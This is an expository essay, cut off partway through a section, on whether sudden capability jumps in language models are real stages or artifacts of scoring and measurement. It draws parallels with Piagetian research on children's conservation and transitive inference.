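# Are capability jumps in language models real stages or measurement artifacts?

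## What it means to claim a stage, in children and in language models

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. As developers build larger models, scores on some tests stay near the level of guessing and then rise steeply from one model to the next. Similar jumps occur while a single model is still learning. A jump here means a large rise in measured performance over a small change in model size, training time or age, whatever its cause. Researchers disagree about whether the model has really changed or the jump comes from how people set and score the test.

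Psychologists had the same disagreement about children. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget (1896–1980) held that thinking develops in stages, and decades of work on that claim produced tests for telling a real stage from an effect of the measurement. Many of those tests also apply to language models, but using them requires knowing what a theorist claims by calling something a stage.

### Piaget and the narrower glass

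Piaget's standard example is the conservation of liquid, the understanding that pouring a drink into another glass doesn't change its amount. *Embodied Action Improves Cognition in Children* (Lozada and Carro, 2016) describes the procedure. The child first confirms that two identical glasses hold equal amounts. The experimenter then empties one into a narrower glass, where the liquid stands higher, and asks whether the amounts are now the same or different, and why. Children below about five to seven tend to say the amounts differ, while children older than seven or eight generally say they are the same.

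Van der Maas and Molenaar (1995) point out in *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development* that a child who has yet to grasp conservation consistently picks the glass with the higher level instead of guessing, and so scores below chance. Very young children score at chance, four- to six-year-olds below it and older children above it. This drop before the improvement suggests that the child replaces one rule with another rather than gradually making fewer mistakes.

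Piaget thought the older child had come to understand that a reverse transformation can cancel any transformation. *Evidence for an inhibitory-control theory of the reasoning brain* summarises his account for a version of the task with rows of tokens. In the water version, pouring the water back restores everything to how it was. This insight isn't specific to water, so it should show up in many other tasks as well.

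Piaget's stage claim has several parts, which Winstanley (2022) sets out in *Stages in Theory and Experiment. Fuzzy-Structuralism and Piagetian Stages*. Each stage has its own characteristic mental structures, and the stages follow one another in a fixed order. A child may pass through them quickly or slowly but cannot skip one, because each is a prerequisite for the next. In the four-stage version, the sensorimotor stage of infancy is followed by the preoperational, concrete-operational and formal-operational stages, and conservation belongs to the concrete-operational stage. Piaget also meant the stages to be real divisions. Brainerd (1978), in *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory*, quotes him denying that they are "subjective cuts arbitrarily made by the research worker".

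One reason to doubt Piaget's stages was that abilities supposed to rest on the same structure appeared years apart. Piaget himself reported that children conserve number at six or seven, mass at about eight and weight only at about ten. In *A Review of Some Piagetian Concepts*, Gelman and Baillargeon (1983) found that most studies comparing a child's success across Piaget's tasks had failed to show high correlations. They granted that this did not refute Piaget, since he had never claimed that all the abilities would appear at once. But they concluded that the evidence no longer supported a major qualitative shift between the preoperational and concrete-operational stages, and they proposed describing development separately for each domain, such as number or classification.

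How the test is given also affects the results. Lozada and Carro gave seven conservation tasks to 105 first-graders. About half of each class, chosen at random, poured, flattened and moved the material themselves, while the others watched an adult do it. Of the children who handled the material, 43% gave the conserving answer on all seven tasks and 3% on none. Of those who watched, 26% gave it on all seven and 30% on none. Such a large difference would be odd if a stage were a settled property of a child's mind.

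Brainerd's own objection was that stage explanations can be circular. If the only evidence that a child is in the preoperational stage is that she fails tasks like the water task, then saying she fails it because she is in that stage merely repeats the observation. To explain anything, a stage needs a cause that investigators can measure separately from the behaviour. As an example of a theory that meets this demand, Brainerd cited a biologist who had divided the development of movement in salamander embryos into five stages and tied each one to events in the nervous system that he could observe independently.

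In 1995 van der Maas and Molenaar called it common knowledge that Piaget's stages had lost their dominant position, but they defended the narrower claim that the change from failing to passing the conservation task is a true discontinuity. One can accept that claim without accepting Piaget's stages. Similarly, one can hold that a language model's ability on a particular task jumps without holding that language models develop in stages.

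### How a language model learns

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. During training, a program shows the model real text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually followed, and adjusts the model slightly to make that token more probable in that context. The program repeats this over billions of tokens.

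Loss measures a language model's error. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over text, so lower is better. The loss on a token is about 4.6 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.01, about 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and zero if it gave 1.

Training adjusts a model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers inside the network that determine its output. Model size is the number of parameters, and the models in this dispute have from millions to hundreds of billions. Researchers also measure scale by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. In most model families, size and training compute grow together.

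Training also involves chance, because the parameters start at random values and the text is usually in random order. A seed is the number that fixes these random choices, so two runs of the same recipe with different seeds are independent, rather like two children raised in the same way. During a run, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. They can follow one model's development as closely as they like by testing its checkpoints in order.

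The designers of a language model specify how it learns but not what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). They don't write the rules of addition or French grammar into the network, for example, so someone has to test the model to find out what it can do. Every ability described below is therefore inferred from a test, as children's abilities are.

### Three disputed jumps

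Average loss falls smoothly as models grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note that scaling laws, the formulas that describe this decline, hold over more than seven orders of magnitude. Some individual abilities do not improve this smoothly. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They add that it could not have been predicted by extending the smaller models' performance curve. On a graph of score against scale, performance stays close to random up to some threshold and then rises well above random.

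The usual example is three-digit addition. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters gets 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion gets 8%, and one with 175 billion gets 80%. The jump to 80% explains why people were surprised, but the last two models differ thirteenfold in size, with no model in between, so these numbers alone don't show how steep the rise was.

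The model size at which an ability appears varies between model families. On a benchmark that mixed addition, subtraction and multiplication, Wei and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-3 scored near the bottom until it reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA until it reached 68 billion. On 14 other tasks, a later Google model, PaLM, scored above chance with 62 billion parameters, while GPT-3 stayed near chance with 175 billion. Better data or a better design may explain the difference. Piaget similarly accepted that the age at which children reach a stage could vary from place to place, as long as the stages came in the same order. Wei and colleagues also warned that all-or-nothing scoring can make gradual improvement look like emergence, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested for this reason.

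Grokking is a sudden rise in performance on unseen examples long after a network has learned its training examples. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered it using small datasets generated by an algorithm, such as an arithmetic table with some entries held back. The network first memorised the entries in its training set, while its answers to the others stayed at chance. Much later in training, performance on the held-back entries rose from chance to perfect. With smaller datasets, this took more training. Grokking is the most dramatic of the three jumps but the furthest from ordinary language models, since each network learned a single narrow task.

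In-context learning is a model's use of earlier parts of its input to predict or answer better, with no change to its weights. For example, a model that has seen an unusual surname near the top of a page can complete it correctly further down. Models lack this ability when training begins, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) traces its onset to a short window in training during which induction heads form. An induction head is a part of a transformer (the network design behind most language models) that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. The researchers checked whether their training schedule had caused the change, and found that the window did not match any scheduled change to the training settings. The same shift also appeared when they trained some of the small models on different text. Afterward, the models were worse at predicting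 a token that broke an earlier pattern, as one would expect from a copying mechanism.

Emergent abilities are jumps across models, whereas grokking and the onset of in-context learning are jumps within one training run. Each point on Wei and colleagues' graphs is a separate model trained from scratch, so the graphs resemble a study that tests one group of five-year-olds and another of eight-year-olds. They do not show any single learner making the jump. Final scores could rise steeply with model size even if each model learned arithmetic gradually. A series of checkpoints from one training run is more like testing the same child every week.

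The two kinds of jump may still be related. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tested checkpoints of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters throughout training. On several benchmarks, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain value, then rose, and the loss predicted the score largely regardless of model size. If that holds generally, a larger model gains an ability by getting further through the same progression as smaller models. The experiment covered a fairly narrow range of model sizes, so it suggests this more than it establishes it.

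### Four explanations

A jump is a measurement artifact when the scoring, task format, sampling or averaging produces it and the learner itself does not change suddenly. This explanation assumes the least about the learner. For example, a child who grows steadily by half a centimetre a month can be too short for a fairground ride for years and then, one day, meet the minimum height.

In fast continuous growth, the learner's ability itself rises steeply but passes through every intermediate level, as height does in a growth spurt. On this account, a test at the right moment would find a child with a partial grasp of conservation, and a model of intermediate size would finish training with an intermediate ability.

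A discontinuity is a switch between two stable states with no stable state in between. A learner in transition might get middling scores by wavering between the old way of answering and the new, but would not settle at those scores. With emergent abilities, no single system makes the switch, so the claim has to be that models just below and just above some size settle into different solutions.

Van der Maas and Molenaar concede that a sudden jump, or even a split of the scores into two separate groups, is hardly enough to distinguish a true discontinuity from acceleration. They therefore look for further signs, called catastrophe flags.

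Piaget claimed that children develop in stages, which are discontinuities that each reorganize several abilities together and that come in a fixed order. In language models, this would mean that three-digit addition appears along with other abilities that depend on the same mechanisms, and that different model families acquire these groups of abilities in the same order.

Brainerd's demand for a separately measurable cause also applies to language models, which are easier to study than children in this respect. Researchers can look for an induction head inside a network without using its test scores, much as the biologist could look at a salamander's nerves. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) would reserve the word "emergence" for cases where task performance comes with new, simpler internal representations of this general sort, but they do not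 require the change to be abrupt. Finding a new mechanism therefore supports the part of the stage claim about reorganization, but other evidence is needed to show that the change was sudden.

Each of these explanations requires more than the one before. An artifact requires only something about the measurement. Fast growth requires a steep change in the learner, a discontinuity also requires an unstable middle, and a stage also involves other abilities and the order in which they develop. If the jump in three-digit addition remains under every change of scoring rule, task format and sample, the artifact explanation is ruled out and the learner did change quickly. We still don't know whether it skipped the middle or whether anything besides addition changed. Berti and colleagues describe the central dispute over emergent abilities as a choice between real jumps and artifacts of the metric,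 but a "real" jump could mean fast growth, a discontinuity or a stage, and evidence of fast growth is not evidence of a stage. The explanations can also overlap in practice, since a coarse score can make a fast rise look faster than it was.

If the jumps are artifacts or fast continuous growth, finer measurements on existing models should help predict what the next model will do. Smaller models' scores may not help if the jumps are discontinuities or stages. A stage would also mean that several new abilities, possibly including dangerous ones, appear together.

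## How a scoring rule can make gradual improvement look sudden

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) developed Wei and colleagues' warning about all-or-nothing scoring into a full argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that a model family's outputs can improve smoothly with size while the score researchers compute from them jumps, and that the jumps reported by then probably arose this way.

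### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as the models in one family grow. Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate this with a power law, (c/N)ᵃ, where N is the number of parameters and c and a are positive constants, but any smooth decline would work. The probability p that the model gives the correct token is e^(−loss), so p rises smoothly as the models grow.

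Now take a task whose answer is L tokens long, and score it by exact match, which counts an answer as right only if every token of it is right. If the model has the same chance p of getting each token right, and its errors are independent of one another, the chance of a fully correct answer is p multiplied by itself L times, or p to the power L. For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Exact-match score |
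|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

On a ten-token answer, a model that improves from 0.5 to 0.8 accuracy per token has learned a great deal, but its exact-match score rises by only about 11 percentage points. Improving from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the score by 55 points. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the slope of this score as L times p to the power L − 1, where p is the per-token accuracy and L is the number of tokens. With ten tokens, the slope is about 0.02 at p = 0.5 and about 6.3 at p = 0.95, so the same small gain in p adds over 300 times as much to the score at 0.95 as at 0.5.

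By contrast, the number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. Schaeffer and colleagues use a similar measure, token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one.

The argument is slightly different for multiple-choice questions, because the answer is usually a single letter. The usual rule gives one point if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and zero otherwise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes such scores as the chance that a continuous quantity exceeds a threshold. On one question, the probability of the correct option might rise from 0.10 to 0.30 without changing the score, and a small further increase that put it above every other option would then change the score from 0 to 1. Across thousands of questions, these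 changes happen at different model sizes, so the average score jumps only if many of them happen at about the same size.

Small tests make improvement look even more sudden. The model in the first row of the table has a true accuracy of about 0.001, so it will get every item wrong on a 100-item test about 90% of the time (0.999 to the power 100). Scores on that test also can't fall between 0 and 1%. A 95% chance of seeing even one correct answer would require about 3,000 items. On a small test, a model that can occasionally do the task will therefore usually look incapable of it. Schaeffer and colleagues add that researchers have usually tested few large models, which leaves wide gaps in the data where the score is rising.

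"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" acknowledges that the independence assumption is false. When a model adds two numbers, for example, one missed carry can make several digits wrong. When errors cluster in the same answers, more answers are entirely right for a given per-token accuracy p, so the exact-match score is higher than p to the power L, where L is the answer's length in tokens. If a model gets each answer either wholly right or wholly wrong, exact match equals p and the scoring rule causes no distortion.

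Even if the assumption holds, there is also a limit to how much the formula explains. Graphs of emergent abilities normally plot model size on a logarithmic axis. Under the power law, the exact-match score is e to the power of −L(c/N)ᵃ, so making L larger has the same effect as making c larger. On a logarithmic axis, this shifts the curve toward larger models without changing its shape. The score for a ten-token answer therefore stays near zero up to a larger model size than the score for a one-token answer, but it then climbs no more steeply. The steepness depends on a, which sets how fast the loss on the task falls.

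If each answer is three tokens long and errors are independent, the earlier scores of 1%, 8% and 80% on three-digit addition correspond to per-token accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%, a much more gradual rise. Even so, the loss on those tokens has to fall about elevenfold between the last two models, whatever the answer length, while model size grows about thirteenfold. Average loss on ordinary text falls far more slowly. Exact-match scoring can therefore explain why the smaller models scored near zero, but it doesn't explain why the family improved so quickly at addition in particular.

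### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their account on arithmetic, using four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, after seeing two worked examples. Under exact match, performance jumped when the answer had four or five digits. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, they found steady improvement. They also generated more test questions and found that every model, including the smallest, beat chance under exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

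Since the outputs were identical under both rules, the difference in shape can only come from the scoring. It's less clear that the smooth curve tracks the ability to add. A model that has learned only that two four-digit numbers sum to a number of four or five digits, or that the first digit of the answer is usually a bit larger than those of the inputs, will improve its edit distance without learning to add. The curve is also smooth only in the sense that its four points show no obvious corner, and the last two points are 26-fold apart in model size.

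The second test used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks on which several developers had published scores. The researchers mostly lacked the models' outputs, so they checked which scoring rules the jumps appeared under. They used an existing "emergence score", which divides the difference between a model family's best and worst results by the size of a typical step from one model to the next. This score is high when most steps are small and one is big. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any possible emergence. In a separate list of emergent abilities that Wei annotated by hand, jumps appeared under 4 metrics, and two of these, multiple-choice grade and exact string match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

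That last figure is the share of claimed cases, each a combination of task, metric and model family, that were found using one of two sharp scoring rules. People often cite it as the share of emergent abilities that are artifacts, but showing that would require rescoring the cases and seeing the jumps disappear. Schaeffer and colleagues did this only for Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs were available, on tasks where LaMDA had jumped under the multiple-choice rule. The jumps disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, a continuous measure of error.

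The remaining cases, fewer than 8%, could be real jumps, more artifacts or chance findings. They appeared under metrics other than the main two, but other metrics can also be sharp. For example, ROUGE-L-Sum scores the overlap between a model's text and one or more reference texts. In simulations, Schaeffer and colleagues found that it drops steeply when the error rate per token rises only slightly. Some jumps will also occur by luck, because at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families make tens of thousands of combinations.

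The share of BIG-Bench results scored with the two rules also matters. If nearly all results came from them, nearly all jumps would too, whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways, so a real change in the model should have appeared under the other metrics as well.

The third test was an attempt to produce jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. The researchers trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted the share of images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Networks that classify handwritten characters showed similar jumps when the researchers gave credit only for classifying every character in a set correctly.

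The image experiments show that a scoring rule can produce a jump by itself, but not that scoring rules produced the jumps in language models. In one place, the paper says that metric choice is "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities", but in another it says that it does not deny that language models could have them. The evidence is enough to support the second, more modest position. It also means that a jump that appears only under exact match is no longer good evidence of a sudden change in the model.

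### Steep curves in research on children

Developmental psychologists had met the same problem decades before. In 1969 John Flavell and Joachim Wohlwill turned Piaget's account of how a child acquires an ability such as conservation into a formula, which van der Maas and Molenaar discuss. The chance that a child passes a task is

A × B¹⁻ᵏ

where A is the chance that the child has the relevant mental operation working, B is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower for harder tasks, and k is how far the child has overcome the particular difficulties of the task.

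At first A and k are both zero, and the child always fails. Then A rises while k stays at zero. On a task of medium difficulty, with B = 0.5, the child passes a quarter of the time when A is 0.5 and half the time when A reaches 1. After that k rises, and the chance of passing goes from 0.5 to about 0.71 when k is 0.5 and to 1 when k is 1. The chance of passing therefore climbs in an S-shape through every intermediate level. Switching A instantly from 0 to 1 would produce a jump, but only because the jump was already assumed in A.

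Psychologists who design tests now more often use the Rasch curve, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. It gives the chance of passing an item as

1 / (1 + e⁽ᵇ⁻ᵃ⁾)

where a is the person's ability and b the item's difficulty, on the same scale. Someone two units below the difficulty of an item passes it 12% of the time, someone level with it 50%, and someone two units above it 88%. A child who gained four units in half a year could go from nearly always failing an item to nearly always passing it, and a psychologist who tested her once a year would see a jump. A strict pass mark would exaggerate it. If a child must give the conserving answer on seven tasks out of seven, as in the strictest count of Lozada and Carro's results, and the answers are independent, a child with a 50% chance on each task passes less than 1% of the time and one with a 90% chance passes 48% of the time.

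Van der Maas and Molenaar object to treating curves like these as models of a discontinuity. In a true discontinuity, a learner could be in either of two stable states under some conditions. Both formulas allow growth to speed up as much as one likes, but they give only one probability of success for any fixed ability and difficulty. The same is true of p to the power L, which gives a single score for each value of p. Van der Maas and Molenaar also say that Flavell and Wohlwill's formula does not predict the wavering between old and new answers that Flavell and Wohlwill expected during the transition.

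### Plotting performance against loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct reply to Schaeffer and colleagues. It reports the checkpoint experiment that Berti and colleagues describe. Du, Zeng and colleagues thought model size was the wrong horizontal axis, because a small model trained on a lot of text can be better than a large one trained on little. They preferred loss, which measures how well a model has learned to predict text.

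"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" describes models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, each trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens. On eight benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and common sense, performance improved steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.11 for the correct token, and then began to rise. These four were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from high school to professional level), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (mathematical word problems). Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and at most 500 billion training tokens,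 stayed close to chance on these four.

To address the criticism that the scoring rule had caused the threshold, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures: the average probability the model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score that Schaeffer and colleagues had used. The Brier score for a question is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the right value (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. The threshold remained under both measures, although the Brier score was already falling before the model reached the threshold.

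Du and colleagues argue that this early fall isn't the relevant kind of learning. Imagine a model that ignores the question and always gives the same four probabilities. If each letter is correct equally often, as in MMLU, the model's average Brier score is 0.5 plus the sum of the squares of those probabilities. A model that puts all its probability on A gets 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. One that answers with 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 gets 0.80, and one that spreads its probability evenly gets 0.75, the lowest score possible without reading the question. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 by becoming less confident in its blind guesses, without learning anything about the exam.

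Du and colleagues use the same point to challenge the LaMDA result. They hypothesize that each Brier score in that test was divided by the number of options, because the scores otherwise look too low to them. If they are right, blind guessing would score 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the one with four and 0.16 on the one with five, and only the largest LaMDA model did better than that. Most of the smooth curve would then show models that were still guessing. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes the reply as moving the debate from whether a metric is continuous to what it should be compared with, and that does seem to be the reply's lasting contribution.

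A Brier score above 0.75 does not prove that a model is only guessing. A model that is always completely certain and is right 40% of the time scores 1.2, far worse than the 0.75 for an even spread, even though its accuracy is better than chance. In this case there is other evidence of guessing, since accuracy on MMLU was also stuck at about 25%. The average probability of the correct option is better evidence because it equals 0.25 for a model that ignores the question, however confident the model is, so a change in confidence alone can't produce a bend in that curve.

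But Du and colleagues applied the continuous measures only to the two multiple-choice exams. For GSM8K, the set of mathematical word problems, they report exact match on the final answer after the model has written out its reasoning. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument fits best when a long chain of steps must all be correct, as in these problems, so the threshold on GSM8K could still be largely an effect of scoring.

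The three *Mirage* researchers, working with other colleagues, later found a related problem with continuous measures. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the calculation from loss to accuracy on multiple-choice questions, in five model families and on twelve benchmarks. On one set of science questions, the log probability of the correct answer tracked training compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. After that probability was divided by the total for all the options, this held for only about 40%, because models also change how much probability they give to the wrong options. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 is right if the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly over three other options, and wrong if it is all on one. Switching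 to the Brier score did not restore the relationship. The loss on the right answer can therefore fall smoothly while the model's ability to tell it from the wrong ones does not improve smoothly, which makes the first step of the original argument less secure for multiple-choice tests than it looked in 2023.

### Loss as a yardstick

How much we can trust a loss threshold also depends on how well loss measures progress. Du and colleagues kept the text, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the architecture fixed, and they warn that loss values from models trained on different text are not directly comparable. Outside those conditions, loss predicts task performance much less reliably. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed a simple, predictable curve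 against loss on only 18 of them, or 39%. Changing the text used to measure loss could even reverse which of two training datasets seemed to produce better models.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 reasoning models from six families on six hard benchmarks. Loss on general web text ranked the models poorly, with an average rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A combination of token-by-token measures on worked solutions to the benchmark problems reached 0.81. The models differed in their training data and kinds of further training, so this result doesn't contradict Du and colleagues. It does mean that a threshold like 2.2 doesn't apply to every model.

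In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers use loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Kaplan replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But loss doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. An ability that appears during that stage can't be placed on the loss axis that Du and colleagues use.

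### Whether a bend is a break

Even if the threshold is real and neither the scoring rule nor the baseline explains it, performance doesn't have to jump there. Du and colleagues, who call the threshold a tipping point, define an emergent ability as one where performance stays at chance until the loss falls below the threshold, then improves as the loss falls further. Their formula allows performance to rise continuously from chance, which puts a corner in the curve, or to jump to a higher value at the threshold. Only the jump would be a discontinuity. The data look like a continuous rise, since Du and colleagues write that performance "gradually climbs" once the loss is below 2.2, and a model slightly past the threshold is only slightly better than chance.

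Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, and they cite Du and colleagues among those who have seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics. The conclusion is fair, but "sharp" here describes a change of direction in the curve. This is evidence against the pure artifact explanation, but it is consistent with continuous growth.

The curve may not have a sharp corner where scores start to rise above chance. A curve that starts very slowly and accelerates looks flat at first, and random variation in guessing makes the early rise even harder to see. On C-Eval, where Du and colleagues used 1,346 questions, chance alone moves a guesser's score by about 1.2 percentage points. A model that knew the answers to 1% of the questions and guessed the rest would gain 0.75 points, too little to detect from one checkpoint. The same gain would be just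 detectable on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, because chance moves the score there by only about 0.4 points.

In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted the questions by how hard smaller models had found them. They scored the models by the squared difference between 1 and the probability given to the correct option. The bend still appeared with this continuous score on MMLU and on an arithmetic task, but the curve became smooth on a set of Persian questions. In the flat stretch before the bend, larger models first got better and then worse on the easy questions, while they first got worse and then better on the hard ones, and the two trends roughly cancelled out in the total.

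One of the hard questions asks which way heat "doesn't flow" under the second law of thermodynamics. On average, the smaller models gave the correct option a probability of 0.18, below the 0.25 of a blind guess, and gave 0.29 to the option that would be correct without the word "doesn't". They seem to have answered the simpler question of which way heat does flow, like the child who consistently picks the glass with the higher water level. A flat average on MMLU is therefore poor evidence that an ability was absent before the average began to rise.

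### What rescaling can and cannot do

Much of the dispute depends on a mathematical point about rescaling scores. If a rescaling is continuous (it has no gaps) and strictly increasing (a better result always gets a higher number), it can make a curve much steeper or flatter, but it can't create or remove a true break. A curve without a break stays that way because a continuous function of a continuous curve is continuous. If the original curve jumps from one value to a higher one, the rescaled curve also jumps, because the two values still get different numbers.

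Raising p to the power L is a rescaling of this type. Exact match can therefore make smooth progress look abrupt, as the table shows, but under the formula it cannot make a continuous improvement in p discontinuous. Likewise, if p itself had a break at some model size, counting wrong tokens instead would not remove it.

Multiple-choice grading turns a range of probabilities into two values, so it is not such a rescaling. On a single question, it can make a gradual change in the probability of the correct option look sudden. It can also hide a sudden change. If that probability jumped from 0.6 to 0.9 between two models, both would get full marks.

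Any curve that rises continuously, without a level stretch, can be rescaled into a straight line, so a claim that an ability appears "sharply" means little without a stated scale and a reason for choosing it. Sometimes there is a good reason to choose exact match. If a program has to copy an account number, an answer with one wrong digit is useless, so a jump in the exact-match score matters to the user. That practical importance doesn't make the jump informative about how the model learns.

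The choice of horizontal axis can also make gradual improvement look sudden. The same ability can rise steeply when plotted against model size and gently when plotted against loss, or the other way round, and its curve against release date can differ from both. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the losses that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. An ability that improved in proportion to the fall in loss would have shown a sudden acceleration in 2026 when plotted against release date.

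A bend, or corner, in a curve depends on the scoring measure less than steepness does but more than a break does. A smooth rescaling whose slope is never zero preserves a corner, but a rescaling with a corner of its own can add or remove one. Du and colleagues found the bend under three measures, so it is unlikely that any one of them created it.

All of this concerns complete curves, but researchers have scores from only a handful of model sizes. Some continuous curve fits any finite set of scores, so these scores cannot establish a break on any scale. Rescoring can show that a jump depends on the metric, but distinguishing a very steep rise from a true break requires closely spaced models or checkpoints and further evidence, such as continuous scores that fall into two separate groups.

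## When a test demands more than the ability it is meant to measure

A child or a model can have an ability and still fail a test of it, because the task also requires something else, such as remembering a list or making sense of an odd question. Psychologists call these extra requirements task demands, and changing the scoring rule doesn't remove them. Psychologists therefore distinguish competence, what a learner knows or can do, from performance, what the learner does on a particular test.

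Flavell and Wohlwill's formula for the chance of passing a task, A × B¹⁻ᵏ, shows how much these demands can matter. Suppose a child already has the relevant mental operation (A = 1) and the task is hard (B = 0.1). As she overcomes the task's particular difficulties, k rises from 0 to 1 and her chance of passing rises from 10% to 100%. If k rises quickly, she will seem to acquire the ability suddenly, although she had it all along.

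To check for this, psychologists remove a task's extra demands and see whether younger children then pass. This differs from making the task easier, a distinction Hu and Frank (2024) illustrate with arithmetic in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. Larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, whereas turning the same sum into a word problem changes what else the child has to do.

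### Four-year-olds and the five rods

Someone who knows that B is longer than C, and C longer than D, can work out that B is longer than D. Piaget thought children could not make this transitive inference until they were about seven or eight. Bryant and Trabasso (1971), in *Transitive Inferences and Memory in Young Children*, argued that younger children could make it if the experimenter made sure they remembered the two premises.

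The usual test also had the opposite fault, because a child could pass it without making any inference. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* explains that with only three rods, the longest is always the longer of its pair and the shortest always the shorter, so a child can answer correctly by remembering one as "longer" and the other as "shorter". Bryant and Trabasso used five rods, A to E, trained children on the four neighbouring pairs, and then asked about B and D. Each of these had been the longer rod in one pair and the shorter in another, so these labels could not give the answer.

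Wright (2020) reports in *Towards a resolution of some outstanding issues in transitive research* that the children trained until they got 90% of the premises right. Even the four-year-olds then answered the question about B and D correctly at least 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Piaget's test seemed to have made the ability appear three or four years late.

There are two reasons for caution. If young children fail because they forget the premises, those who remember them should make the inference more often, but Wright notes that Brainerd and a colleague found remembering the premises and making the inference to be statistically independent. It is also unclear whether the trained task still measures logical inference. Squirrel monkeys did about as well on a five-item version as four-year-old children, according to *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after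 massed training*, and four hens passed a six-item version in *Transitive reasoning in the adult domestic hen in a six-term series task*. The hen researchers did argue against a simple explanation by reward, since three of the birds made choices that did not depend on how often each item had been rewarded.

Wright describes a more telling case, involving a five-year-old and two adults of similar mental age. They learned two separate five-item lists and then had to compare B from one list with D from the other. Nothing they had learned showed how items in different lists compared, yet they chose B every time. They seem to have learned roughly how high each item ranked, which is enough to pass the ordinary test without deducing anything.

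Wright's experiments also suggest that the two tasks measure different things. Seven-year-olds did better on a three-item task without training than on the five-item task with training, and scores improved with age only on the three-item task. He concluded that the five-item task draws on learned associations and the three-item task on analytic reasoning. So when younger children pass a modified test, either the old test underestimated their ability or the new one can be passed without that ability.

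### Explaining an answer or merely giving it

The scoring of conservation tests raises the same problem. Piaget required a valid verbal explanation, which fails a child who understands that the amount of water stays the same but can't say why. Accepting an answer without an explanation avoids this but passes some children who don't understand. With three possible answers (this side has more, that side has more, or they are the same), a child who guesses is right a third of the time. If the amounts are always equal, a child who always says "the same" gets every question right.

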